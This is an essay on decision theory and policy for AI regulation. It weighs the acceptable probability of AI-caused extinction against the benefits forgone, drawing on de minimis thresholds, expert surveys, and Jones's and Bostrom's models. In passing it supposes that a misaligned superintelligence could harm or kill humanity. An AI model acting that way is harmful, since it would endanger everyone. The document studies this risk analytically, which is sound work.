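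Asteroid-defence budgets are weak evidence about how bad extinction is. Chevalier notes that the public may misjudge tiny probabilities, and that each country has a reason to let others pay. A budget also shows only what a political system managed to agree on, and people could well want more protection than they get. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

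American figures also fit the rest of the world badly. Jones's $10 million per life equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. If people everywhere valued their lives at 180 years of their own consumption, the total for everyone alive would be about $18,000 trillion instead of $82,000 trillion. The threshold would then be 1 in 15,000 for the delay and about 5% for the ban. This method reflects what people can afford, but it values a poor person's life at a fraction of a rich person's, which few governments would want to say openly.

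With this much freedom, a regulator can pick a cap to get the answer they want. Parson expects people to use numbers like Posner's mainly to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds. The value of a statistical life leaves less room for this, because agencies already use it for road safety and pollution, and a regulator who wanted a different figure for AI would have to explain why. It would also help to fix the figure before any particular system comes up for approval, as Kent wanted for colliders. But no standard figure exists for future generations, and the table shows that they can matter more than everything else combined.

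### Why a company's own threshold is too high

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a delay would cost it $20 billion. Even if a catastrophe would wipe the company out, its R is only 50, so it would release a system with up to about a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is more than 1,300 times society's threshold of 1 in 68,000.

The gap arises because the company bears a much larger share of the cost of caution than of the harm. It pays a sixtieth of the $1.2 trillion cost of the delay, but at most 1/82,000 of the cost of extinction. Its staff would die too, but even 10,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each, would add only $100 billion to the loss.

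A legal limit on damages widens the gap. If a catastrophe left the company in business and the law limited its payments to $10 billion, the company would lose less from the catastrophe than from the delay, and its threshold would rise to 67%. The limit doesn't reduce the victims' losses, so a regulator who used the company's figure as the cap on the harm would understate it.

Removing the limit would not be enough, because bankruptcy would still limit how much could be recovered. After extinction, there would also be no courts and nobody to sue. Leigh adds that future people can't sue or buy insurance today, although they have the most to lose. Compulsory insurance would also fall short, because no insurer could pay $82,000 trillion.

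Charging for the risk in advance avoids having to collect damages afterwards. For a system with a 1 in 68,000 chance of causing extinction, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1.2 trillion, more than this company is worth. Jones raises the milder possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would fund useful work, but it would give developers no extra reason to hold back a risky system unless it rose with the danger of each system.

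## Can very small probabilities of catastrophe be ignored?

A regulator who cannot settle how bad extinction is could instead treat every probability below some level, t, as zero, however large the loss. The regulator would then stop a system only if its probability of danger were above both p* and t, so once R exceeds about 1/t, raising R further does not affect the decision.

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is about three centuries old. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it for the St Petersburg game, and later writers suggested specific thresholds, which Kosonen (2022) describes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old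 man's, because he thought nobody worried about that difference.

Risk regulators use the term *de minimis* threshold for a probability below which a risk can be ignored, and a lifetime risk of one in a million is a common example. The main modern defence of ignoring probabilities below some threshold is Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who chase tiny chances of enormous prizes will very probably end up poor and close to death, with only one life in which to recover. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row, but he thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

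The choice of level matters a good deal for AI. In the earlier examples, the tests with a shared flaw could lower the probability of danger to 1 in 9,900 at best, which is just above Buffon's level. The safety argument that might be flawed could lower it to about 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would not. No evidence about AI brings the probability near Monton's level, so adopting that level would do almost nothing to stop the slide towards prohibition.

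### Slicing a risk until it disappears

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in the next hundred years, and the regulator ignores any probability below one in a million. The chance of extinction on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million. If each day counts as a separate outcome, the regulator ignores every day, and therefore the entire 1% risk. Kosonen makes the same point with hours, and sees no privileged way to divide up the possibilities.

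Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so improbable that a player who ignores improbable results has nothing left to consider.

One repair, from *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to merge neighbouring outcomes before deciding what to ignore. Kosonen discusses a tidier version, tail discounting, which ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, each with a total probability of t. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones doesn't change the ranking, so the 1% risk of extinction still counts.

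Oddly, though, tail discounting can make a regulator count an outcome it used to ignore, just because something worse has become possible. Suppose t is 1 in 10,000, extinction has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and nothing worse can happen. The regulator ignores extinction. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a future so miserable that extinction would be better. The worst 1 in 10,000 of the probability, which the regulator ignores, now consists entirely of the miserable future, so extinction counts in full, although it is no more likely than before.

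### Many ignored risks add up

Slicing a risk into small pieces is partly a problem of how the risk is described, but risks also come in separate pieces. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people an independent one in two million chance of dying. Each person's risk is below one in a million, but the chemical is 99.3% certain to kill somebody.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that regulators who ignore risks below a set probability face a dilemma. If they apply the threshold locally, they may ignore a virtually certain death. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to predict every other chemical that anyone will introduce, which they cannot do. Applying the rule properly therefore saves none of the effort it was meant to save.

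Suppose an AI regulator ignores any probability below Buffon's level, and each new system has a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator would ignore the risk from every system, but after 1,000 systems the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 8.7%.

Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith reply that people should judge similar choices together and ignore their risks only if the total is below the threshold. That seems right, and a regulator could approximate it by setting a limit on total risk for a decade and dividing it among the systems expected in that time. But the regulator would then have to estimate small risks, and so would no longer be ignoring them. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report that Aven and Seif still defend the principle of ignoring very small risks as useful in practice, but are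 not convinced themselves.

The total may also depend on other people's choices. In one of Kosonen's examples, many defence systems could each fire at an approaching asteroid. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance to save the small cost of firing, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve as a group, but then somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. If it includes enough people, hardly any probability is small enough to ignore.

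### Free safeguards and changes of mind

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring a risk completely. They imagine two paints for a playground that are identical except that one carries a minute risk of cancer. A rule that treats this risk as zero ranks the paints equally, which is plainly wrong. Letting ignored risks break ties fixes that case, but the rule would still favor the riskier paint if the safer one cost a penny more.

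A regulator that ignores small probabilities may also pay to prevent its own later precautions. Suppose it ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, and a new system has a one in four chance of going ahead. If the system goes ahead, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe unless the regulator buys a $100 million safeguard. The regulator would buy the safeguard then, because the risk would be above its threshold. But today the total risk is only 1 in 20,000, so the regulator ignores it and sees the future purchase as an expected waste of $25 million. It would therefore pay $10 million now for a law forbidding the purchase, even though it could decline to buy later for free. This example adapts what Kosonen calls a money pump. She examines several ways for people who ignore small probabilities to escape it and finds none satisfactory.

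Martin Smith has tried to save the de minimis principle by proposing that we ignore *abnormal* events instead of improbable ones. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson give three arguments against this version too.

A more promising defence is that the evidence is too limited. Monton points out that people can't assign precise probabilities to very remote possibilities, so a decision that depends on whether a risk is one in a billion or one in ten billion depends on guesswork. This is a fair reason to disregard threats from strangers who claim magic powers, but a dangerous one for disregarding AI risk. If the evidence can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from zero, it can't show that the probability is zero, and at R = 8 million, a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe carries the same expected loss as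 80 false alarms.

People regularly ignore tiny risks, and they have to. But Kokotajlo (2018) notes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a principle for dismissing small chances of preventing extinction that would not also dismiss the reasons to wear seatbelts, vote and build safer nuclear reactors.

### Should the probability shrink as the stakes grow?

Robin Hanson's answer to Pascal's mugging is to lower the probability of a claimed loss in proportion to the number of people at stake, so it sets no fixed probability below which a risk can be ignored. If a claimed loss of L has a probability of at most c/L, for some constant c, it adds at most c to the expected loss.

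This protects against a single claim but not against an endless list of them, such as the earlier list on which each disaster adds 1 to the expected loss. To keep the total finite, the probability has to fall somewhat faster than the loss rises. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than L is at most

c/L^(1+a), with a above zero.

The part of the loss that exceeds the loss from one false alarm then adds at most c/a to the expected loss. With c = 1% and a = 1, it adds at most a hundredth of the loss from one false alarm, however bad the worst outcomes are, so it could never justify stopping a system by itself.

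Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar result in 2011 by considering how weak the evidence for extreme estimates usually is. Suppose that before seeing an estimate, a person's beliefs about the true value follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X then arrives, with an error whose standard deviation is s. The person's best revised estimate is

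X/(1 + s²).

If the error is as large as the estimate (s = X), an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01, so more extreme claims should change people's beliefs less. This result depends on starting with a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. The correction can be much weaker with a fat-tailed starting belief, of the kind Weitzman thought appropriate for catastrophes.

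Both ideas work best against the largest figures in the debate. The claim that today's decisions settle the fate of 10⁵² future people implies extraordinary influence and rests on a long chain of guesses, and Hanson's penalty would cancel it. Both ideas are much weaker against the claim that an AI system could kill the people now alive. Those eight billion people certainly exist, and a regulator who approves systems with a billion users has ordinary evidence of having unusual influence. Whether the system is dangerous remains uncertain, and a rule about large numbers can't determine that.

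### Is AI danger a tiny-probability case?

Most experts who have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe think it cannot be ignored. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI.

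The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2100 and gave participants months to try to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events.

The institute asked a different question in May and June 2026, in a regular survey whose panel had included 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the new question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Experts answered it once assuming that AI remains a capable assistant and once assuming that, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental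 and physical tasks.

| Who answered | What AI causes | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey published in 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (middle half of answers: 0.25% to 12%) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (a quarter said 1% or more) |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
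| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's level, though the lowest quarter of them gave figures close to zero. If a single decision carried a 0.38% risk, stopping would be the better choice at any R above 262.

Other surveys give higher figures because they count smaller disasters as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions and judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

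The 2026 forecasts also provide a rough test of whether probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For the death of over 10% of humanity by the same date, the medians were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The death threshold rises about 16 million times, from 50 people to about 820 million, while the probability falls only 12 to 62 times. If these experts are roughly right, the largest disasters account for most of the expected loss, and neither Hanson's condition nor the stricter one holds.

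So ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't change decisions about AI as a whole, but it could wrongly change decisions about individual systems. If a 3% risk is spread evenly over 1,000 systems, each carries a risk of about 3 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's level. A regulator who applied that level to one system at a time would dismiss the entire 3%.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory. Astronomers can use both for asteroid risk, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases or reliable theory to draw on, so they rely on personal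 judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of the upper-quartile AI expert and the lower-quartile superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good but never says less than 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone being able to tell from their record. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

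The surveys have problems too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention criticism that the researchers who answered Grace's survey may differ from those who didn't. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found from open-ended answers that researchers' main worries were more immediate and more varied than extinction. That doesn't contradict a 5% estimate, because a person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about something else. Question wording can also mislead. According to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after critics objected to how it had presented one question.

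Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such forecasts, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander answers that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* as a useful addition to other tools, partly because they let people check who has been right about AI progress.

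Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Englander is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a serious political argument, but the decision still requires a probability. A regulator who allows a system at R = 8 million is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below about one in eight million, and no track record supports that figure either.

Distrusting the forecasters also lowers the estimate less than one might expect. Someone who gives the AI experts' 3% forecast only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, still has an estimate of 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that 10% is far too generous. They compare the forecasts to a bare assertion that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, which nobody would give a 10% chance of being right. The disagreement is over whether the arguments behind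 the AI forecasts give them any more support than that assertion has.

How much the disagreement matters depends on R. At R = 99, the threshold is 1%, which lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', so a regulator deciding about AI as a whole would need to know which group to believe. At R = 1 million, the threshold is about one in a million, and the disagreement would hardly matter. Even if the superforecasters had overstated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would be about four in a million, still above the threshold.

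## How much AI risk is acceptable once forgone benefits are counted?

In most of the examples so far, a false alarm has been cheap: a delay, some lost revenue, at worst the equivalent of a thousand deaths. But a safe AI system might cure cancer, and stopping it would then cost millions of lives. Counting those lives lowers R and raises the probability of danger that a regulator should accept. One way to see by how much is to calculate an acceptable-risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI still has the better expected result. The cutoff is p* under another name, so it also gives R:

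R = (1 − cutoff)/cutoff.

### Trading survival for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides once how many years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately and that consumption then stays constant.

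Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g.

The expected loss of life, measured in consumption, is the yearly risk multiplied by v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the loss is 6% and the gain in consumption is 10%, so they should switch the AI on. At 2%, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so they should never start.

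As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, as in the −1/C function from Weitzman's theorem, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have taken a 2% risk.

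### The cutoff for a single decision

Jones's richer model has a single choice, whether to adopt AI for good at a one-time risk of extinction, and it allows for AI that also makes people live longer. Let U be the total well-being of everyone over time, per person now alive. Today's consumption is 1, and death counts as 0. For γ above 1,

U(g, m) = ū/(r + m) − 1/[(γ − 1) × (r + m + (γ − 1)g)].

Here m is the yearly death rate, r is the discount rate minus the birth rate, and ū is the most well-being one person can have in a year, however rich. Since extinction brings U to zero, the cutoff is

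1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He sets the discount rate, r, at 1%. The curvature of utility, γ, is 2, and a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption (v = 6). These values imply that ū, the constant in the utility function, is 7, and that lifetime utility without AI, U, is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U is about 341.7, so the highest acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%. Extinction would lose 325 units of utility and a needless ban would lose 16.7, so R, the ratio of the two losses, is about 19.

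| What a safe AI brings | Cutoff, γ = 1.01 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% (R = 1.9) | 4.9% (R = 19) | 1.9% (R = 52) |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% (R = 0.07) | 7.1% (R = 13) | 2.6% (R = 38) |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% (R = 0.75) | 29% (R = 2.4) | 26.5% (R = 2.8) |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% (R = 0.05) | 30% (R = 2.3) | 27% (R = 2.7) |

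None of these cost ratios is nearly high enough to justify a blanket prohibition. With the pass/fail test and a base rate of 1%, a regulator should allow only the systems that pass if R = 19, and all systems if R = 2.4. The case for allowing AI as a whole is less clear, because the median researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, which is almost exactly the cutoff for γ = 2 without health gains.

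The figure for v is also American. World consumption is only about $12,000 per person. At that level, the same formula gives a cutoff of 17% instead of 4.9%, because poorer people gain more from growth.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

With γ = 2, U can't exceed 350 unless people live longer, and ordinary growth already brings it to 325. Infinite consumption adds only 25 units, compared with 16.7 from growth of 10%. With γ at or below 1, U has no upper limit and the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival, however small, justifies the gamble. Jones finds this unappealing. It is the same fanaticism that made Pascal's mugging a problem, except that here it concerns gains.

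The ceiling might rise, though. Houlden (2024), who summarised and extended the paper in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, reports Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person can live better today than one could a thousand years ago, because people have since invented medicines and much else. If AI raised ū from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to 19%. So the low cutoffs depend on the assumption that AI mostly gives people more of what they can already buy.

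### Longer lives and the discount rate

Health gains matter much more than growth because extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling that limits the value of growth. A lower chance of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying from AI. This offset works only because Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that adopting their view could lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

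Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls towards zero as the discount rate, net of births and deaths, approaches zero. This is because extinction is permanent, but AI's advantage lasts only until ordinary growth makes people nearly as well off. With r at −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3.

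If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in r raises both cutoffs to about 91%. Adding r to the death rate gives 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The whole future is then worth as much as 182 years at full value without AI and 2,000 years with it, so AI appears to make the future eleven times as valuable.

Most of that gain comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births each year stays constant, and doubling everyone's lifespan with no discounting gives a cutoff of 50%.

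Houlden describes a later version of the model that separates how people discount their own futures from how society discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the discounted value of a life from 50 years to about 67, which gives a cutoff of 25%. In a 2025 summary, Jones reports that this figure holds even with no social discounting, and puts the cutoff without health gains at 2% or less for γ = 2 or 3. The 91% cutoff is therefore not a robust result of valuing the future.

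In *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how much additional people count. The post starts from a cutoff of about 30% and supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff rises to 52% if every additional person counts equally and to 36% if well-being depends on the logarithm of the population, but falls to 8% if additional people count for less still. The post also warns against using such a cutoff repeatedly, because a society that took a 30% risk at each of five turning points would have only a 17% chance of surviving them all.

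### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. Some critics of AI instead compare building it to Russian roulette.

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

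(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The cutoff is 97%, and R is 40/1,360, or about 0.03, so on this accounting a needless permanent ban is 34 times as bad as extinction. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and R would be 2.

Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, so he also tries a version in which each extra year counts for less than the one before. With his middle setting, taken from health economics, the 97% cutoff falls only to about 93% because the potential gain is so large.

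In later discussion, Bostrom said the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out much, including the option of waiting.

### From "launch now" to a short wait

Suppose safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Let k be the corresponding continuous rate, m₀ today's death rate (1 in 40 per year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

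(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Each year of waiting kills about one person in 40, who then misses the benefits. Waiting is worthwhile while it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than enough to make up for those deaths. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
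| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| Risk at launch, after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

The main change from the simple model is in the last row, where people can wait while safety improves by 10% a year. This lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 19%. The longest waits occur when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

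Bostrom then varies the assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% lengthens the recommended wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the wait would shorten to 6.7 years. Even if it were infinitely good, people should still wait about three and a half years, because a better life afterward also makes it more important to survive the launch.

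Bostrom expects safety progress to be moderate until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, and then very rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, until the easy problems are solved. Under these assumptions, he finds that the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years just before full deployment. In many cases, speeding up beforehand also helps, because it brings the productive stage sooner.

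He also adds safety tests, which brings his model closer to the rule for warning signs. The regulator starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk fails a test 40% of the time. The average risk just before the first test is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. The best policy is then to launch early after several passes and hold back after fails, instead of fixing a date in advance.

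All these waits depend on how fast safety work progresses, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses how to pace AI development when the productivity of that work is uncertain.

### Delaying a benefit is not losing it

The 97% and 29% cutoffs apply to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. Most regulators can instead stop a system this year and allow it next year. A false alarm then does only as much harm as the delay, so R is higher and the cutoff is lower. The table applies Jones's formula (with γ = 2) and Bostrom's (with no discounting) to a delay that removes the whole risk.

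| Alternative to launching now | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth, half the death rate | Bostrom: life expectancy of 60 more years | Bostrom: 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 4.9% | 29% | 33% | 97% |
| Ten-year delay | 1.6% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 21% |
| One-year delay | 0.19% | 0.64% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

If a one-year delay removed only half the risk, the figures in the last row would roughly double. Even at the strictest of them, 0.19%, which corresponds to an R of about 520, one pass on the pass/fail test is enough to clear a system. That figure is far above the earlier threshold of 1 in 68,000, which was for a delay costing $1.2 trillion, or about 1% of a year's world output. In Jones's model, by contrast, a year without fast growth costs the equivalent of 65% of a year's consumption.

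Jones's original model assumes no growth once the AI is off. Houlden instead assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year, which shortens the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility and cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its value. The pause helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it makes the future about 3% more valuable.

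### Ten million years or five months?

In Bostrom's 2026 model, when the remaining risk is small, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months. In 2003, Bostrom had put the worthwhile delay at over ten million years.

The figures differ because the earlier one includes everyone who might ever live, while the later one includes only people now alive, many of whom would die during even a short delay. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

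We can add future people to the 2026 model to see how much they matter. Suppose each would live for 100 years, and that a successful AI launch would not change their number or lifespans.

| Future people who count | Cutoff compared with a permanent ban | Cutoff compared with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.4% |
| 4 billion | 94% | 2.3% |
| 30 billion | 77% | 1.9% |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |

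The four billion is Thorstad's figure for a world with a 20% risk of extinction per century. It barely changes the result, while Bostrom's own modest estimate of 10¹⁶ changes it completely. But if AI would lengthen future people's lives as much as ours, a permanent ban would harm them too, and the first column would return to about 97%. The second column would stay low, since people born in a thousand years lose almost nothing if AI arrives a year late. Concern for future generations is therefore a much better argument for delaying AI than for giving it up.

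Critics of the 2026 paper object that people now alive care about what happens after their deaths, so even a calculation about their interests should include the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people who care only about their own lifespans is 9.4 years away. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 20 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

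Bostrom replied that he does not consider the narrow view a complete account of what matters, but that it may be part of a better one. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. That is true, but every government also cares whether its country will have any future citizens.

### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

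A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but launching superintelligence would expose eight billion people to the risk, including those who would refuse. Their interests also differ. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait before launch of about four months for people who expect to live another 10 years, and nearly 13 years for people who expect another 60.

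The acceptable risk also depends on income. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI, but anyone who consumes less than about 86% as much should accept. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, favours an earlier launch. This assumes that they would share in the benefits, but he leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries or between developers and everyone else. If only the rich received the treatments, the poor would bear the risk without benefiting.

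Critics also point out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would reject the second deal. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future has a reason to think the first is even worse, because the second leaves about 250 million survivors who could rebuild.

Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to the unequal outcomes of a lottery. These are fair points about the lottery, but they don't change the fact that people haven't consented to the gamble.

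Both writers also count extinction as the worst outcome. The cutoffs would be lower if a failed launch could leave people alive in misery. But they could instead be too low if misalignment is less harmful than assumed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, would harm humans. Bostrom similarly notes that the acceptable probability of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone.

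### Could safer AI bring the same benefits?

Stopping a dangerous system gives up only the benefits that nothing safer could provide. Suppose narrower medical AI could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, and the dangerous system would add only faster growth. In Jones's model with γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk from the dangerous system then falls from 29% to 4.3%. Jones lists a focus on narrow AI, such as medical research, as one possible way to reduce the risk.

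Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years does now. But he expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to take a long time, and has said that progress on longevity has been slow so far. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a large gap because his argument depends on how long people would live without superintelligence.

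The 1,400-year figure is just as uncertain. Bostrom calls it conservative because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying minds into computers. But some people might not want to live that long, and someone who thinks 70 good years are enough would accept much less risk. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view are probably confusing age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

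Superintelligence might also fail to deliver these benefits. If a safe launch had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise changed nothing, the cutoff would be 77%. With a 1% chance, it would still be 25%. A small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate this calculation, just as a small chance of 10¹⁶ future lives dominated the case for caution, so a regulator who distrusts one argument has reason to distrust the other.

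## What if prohibiting AI also carries a risk of catastrophe?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that stopping a dangerous system removes the danger. But a ban might itself lead to a catastrophe. Let L be the loss if a dangerous system goes ahead, q the probability of an equally large loss under prohibition, and B the benefits that prohibition gives up. Allowing the system has an expected loss of pL, and prohibiting it has an expected loss of qL + B. Prohibition is therefore right only if

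p > q + B/L.

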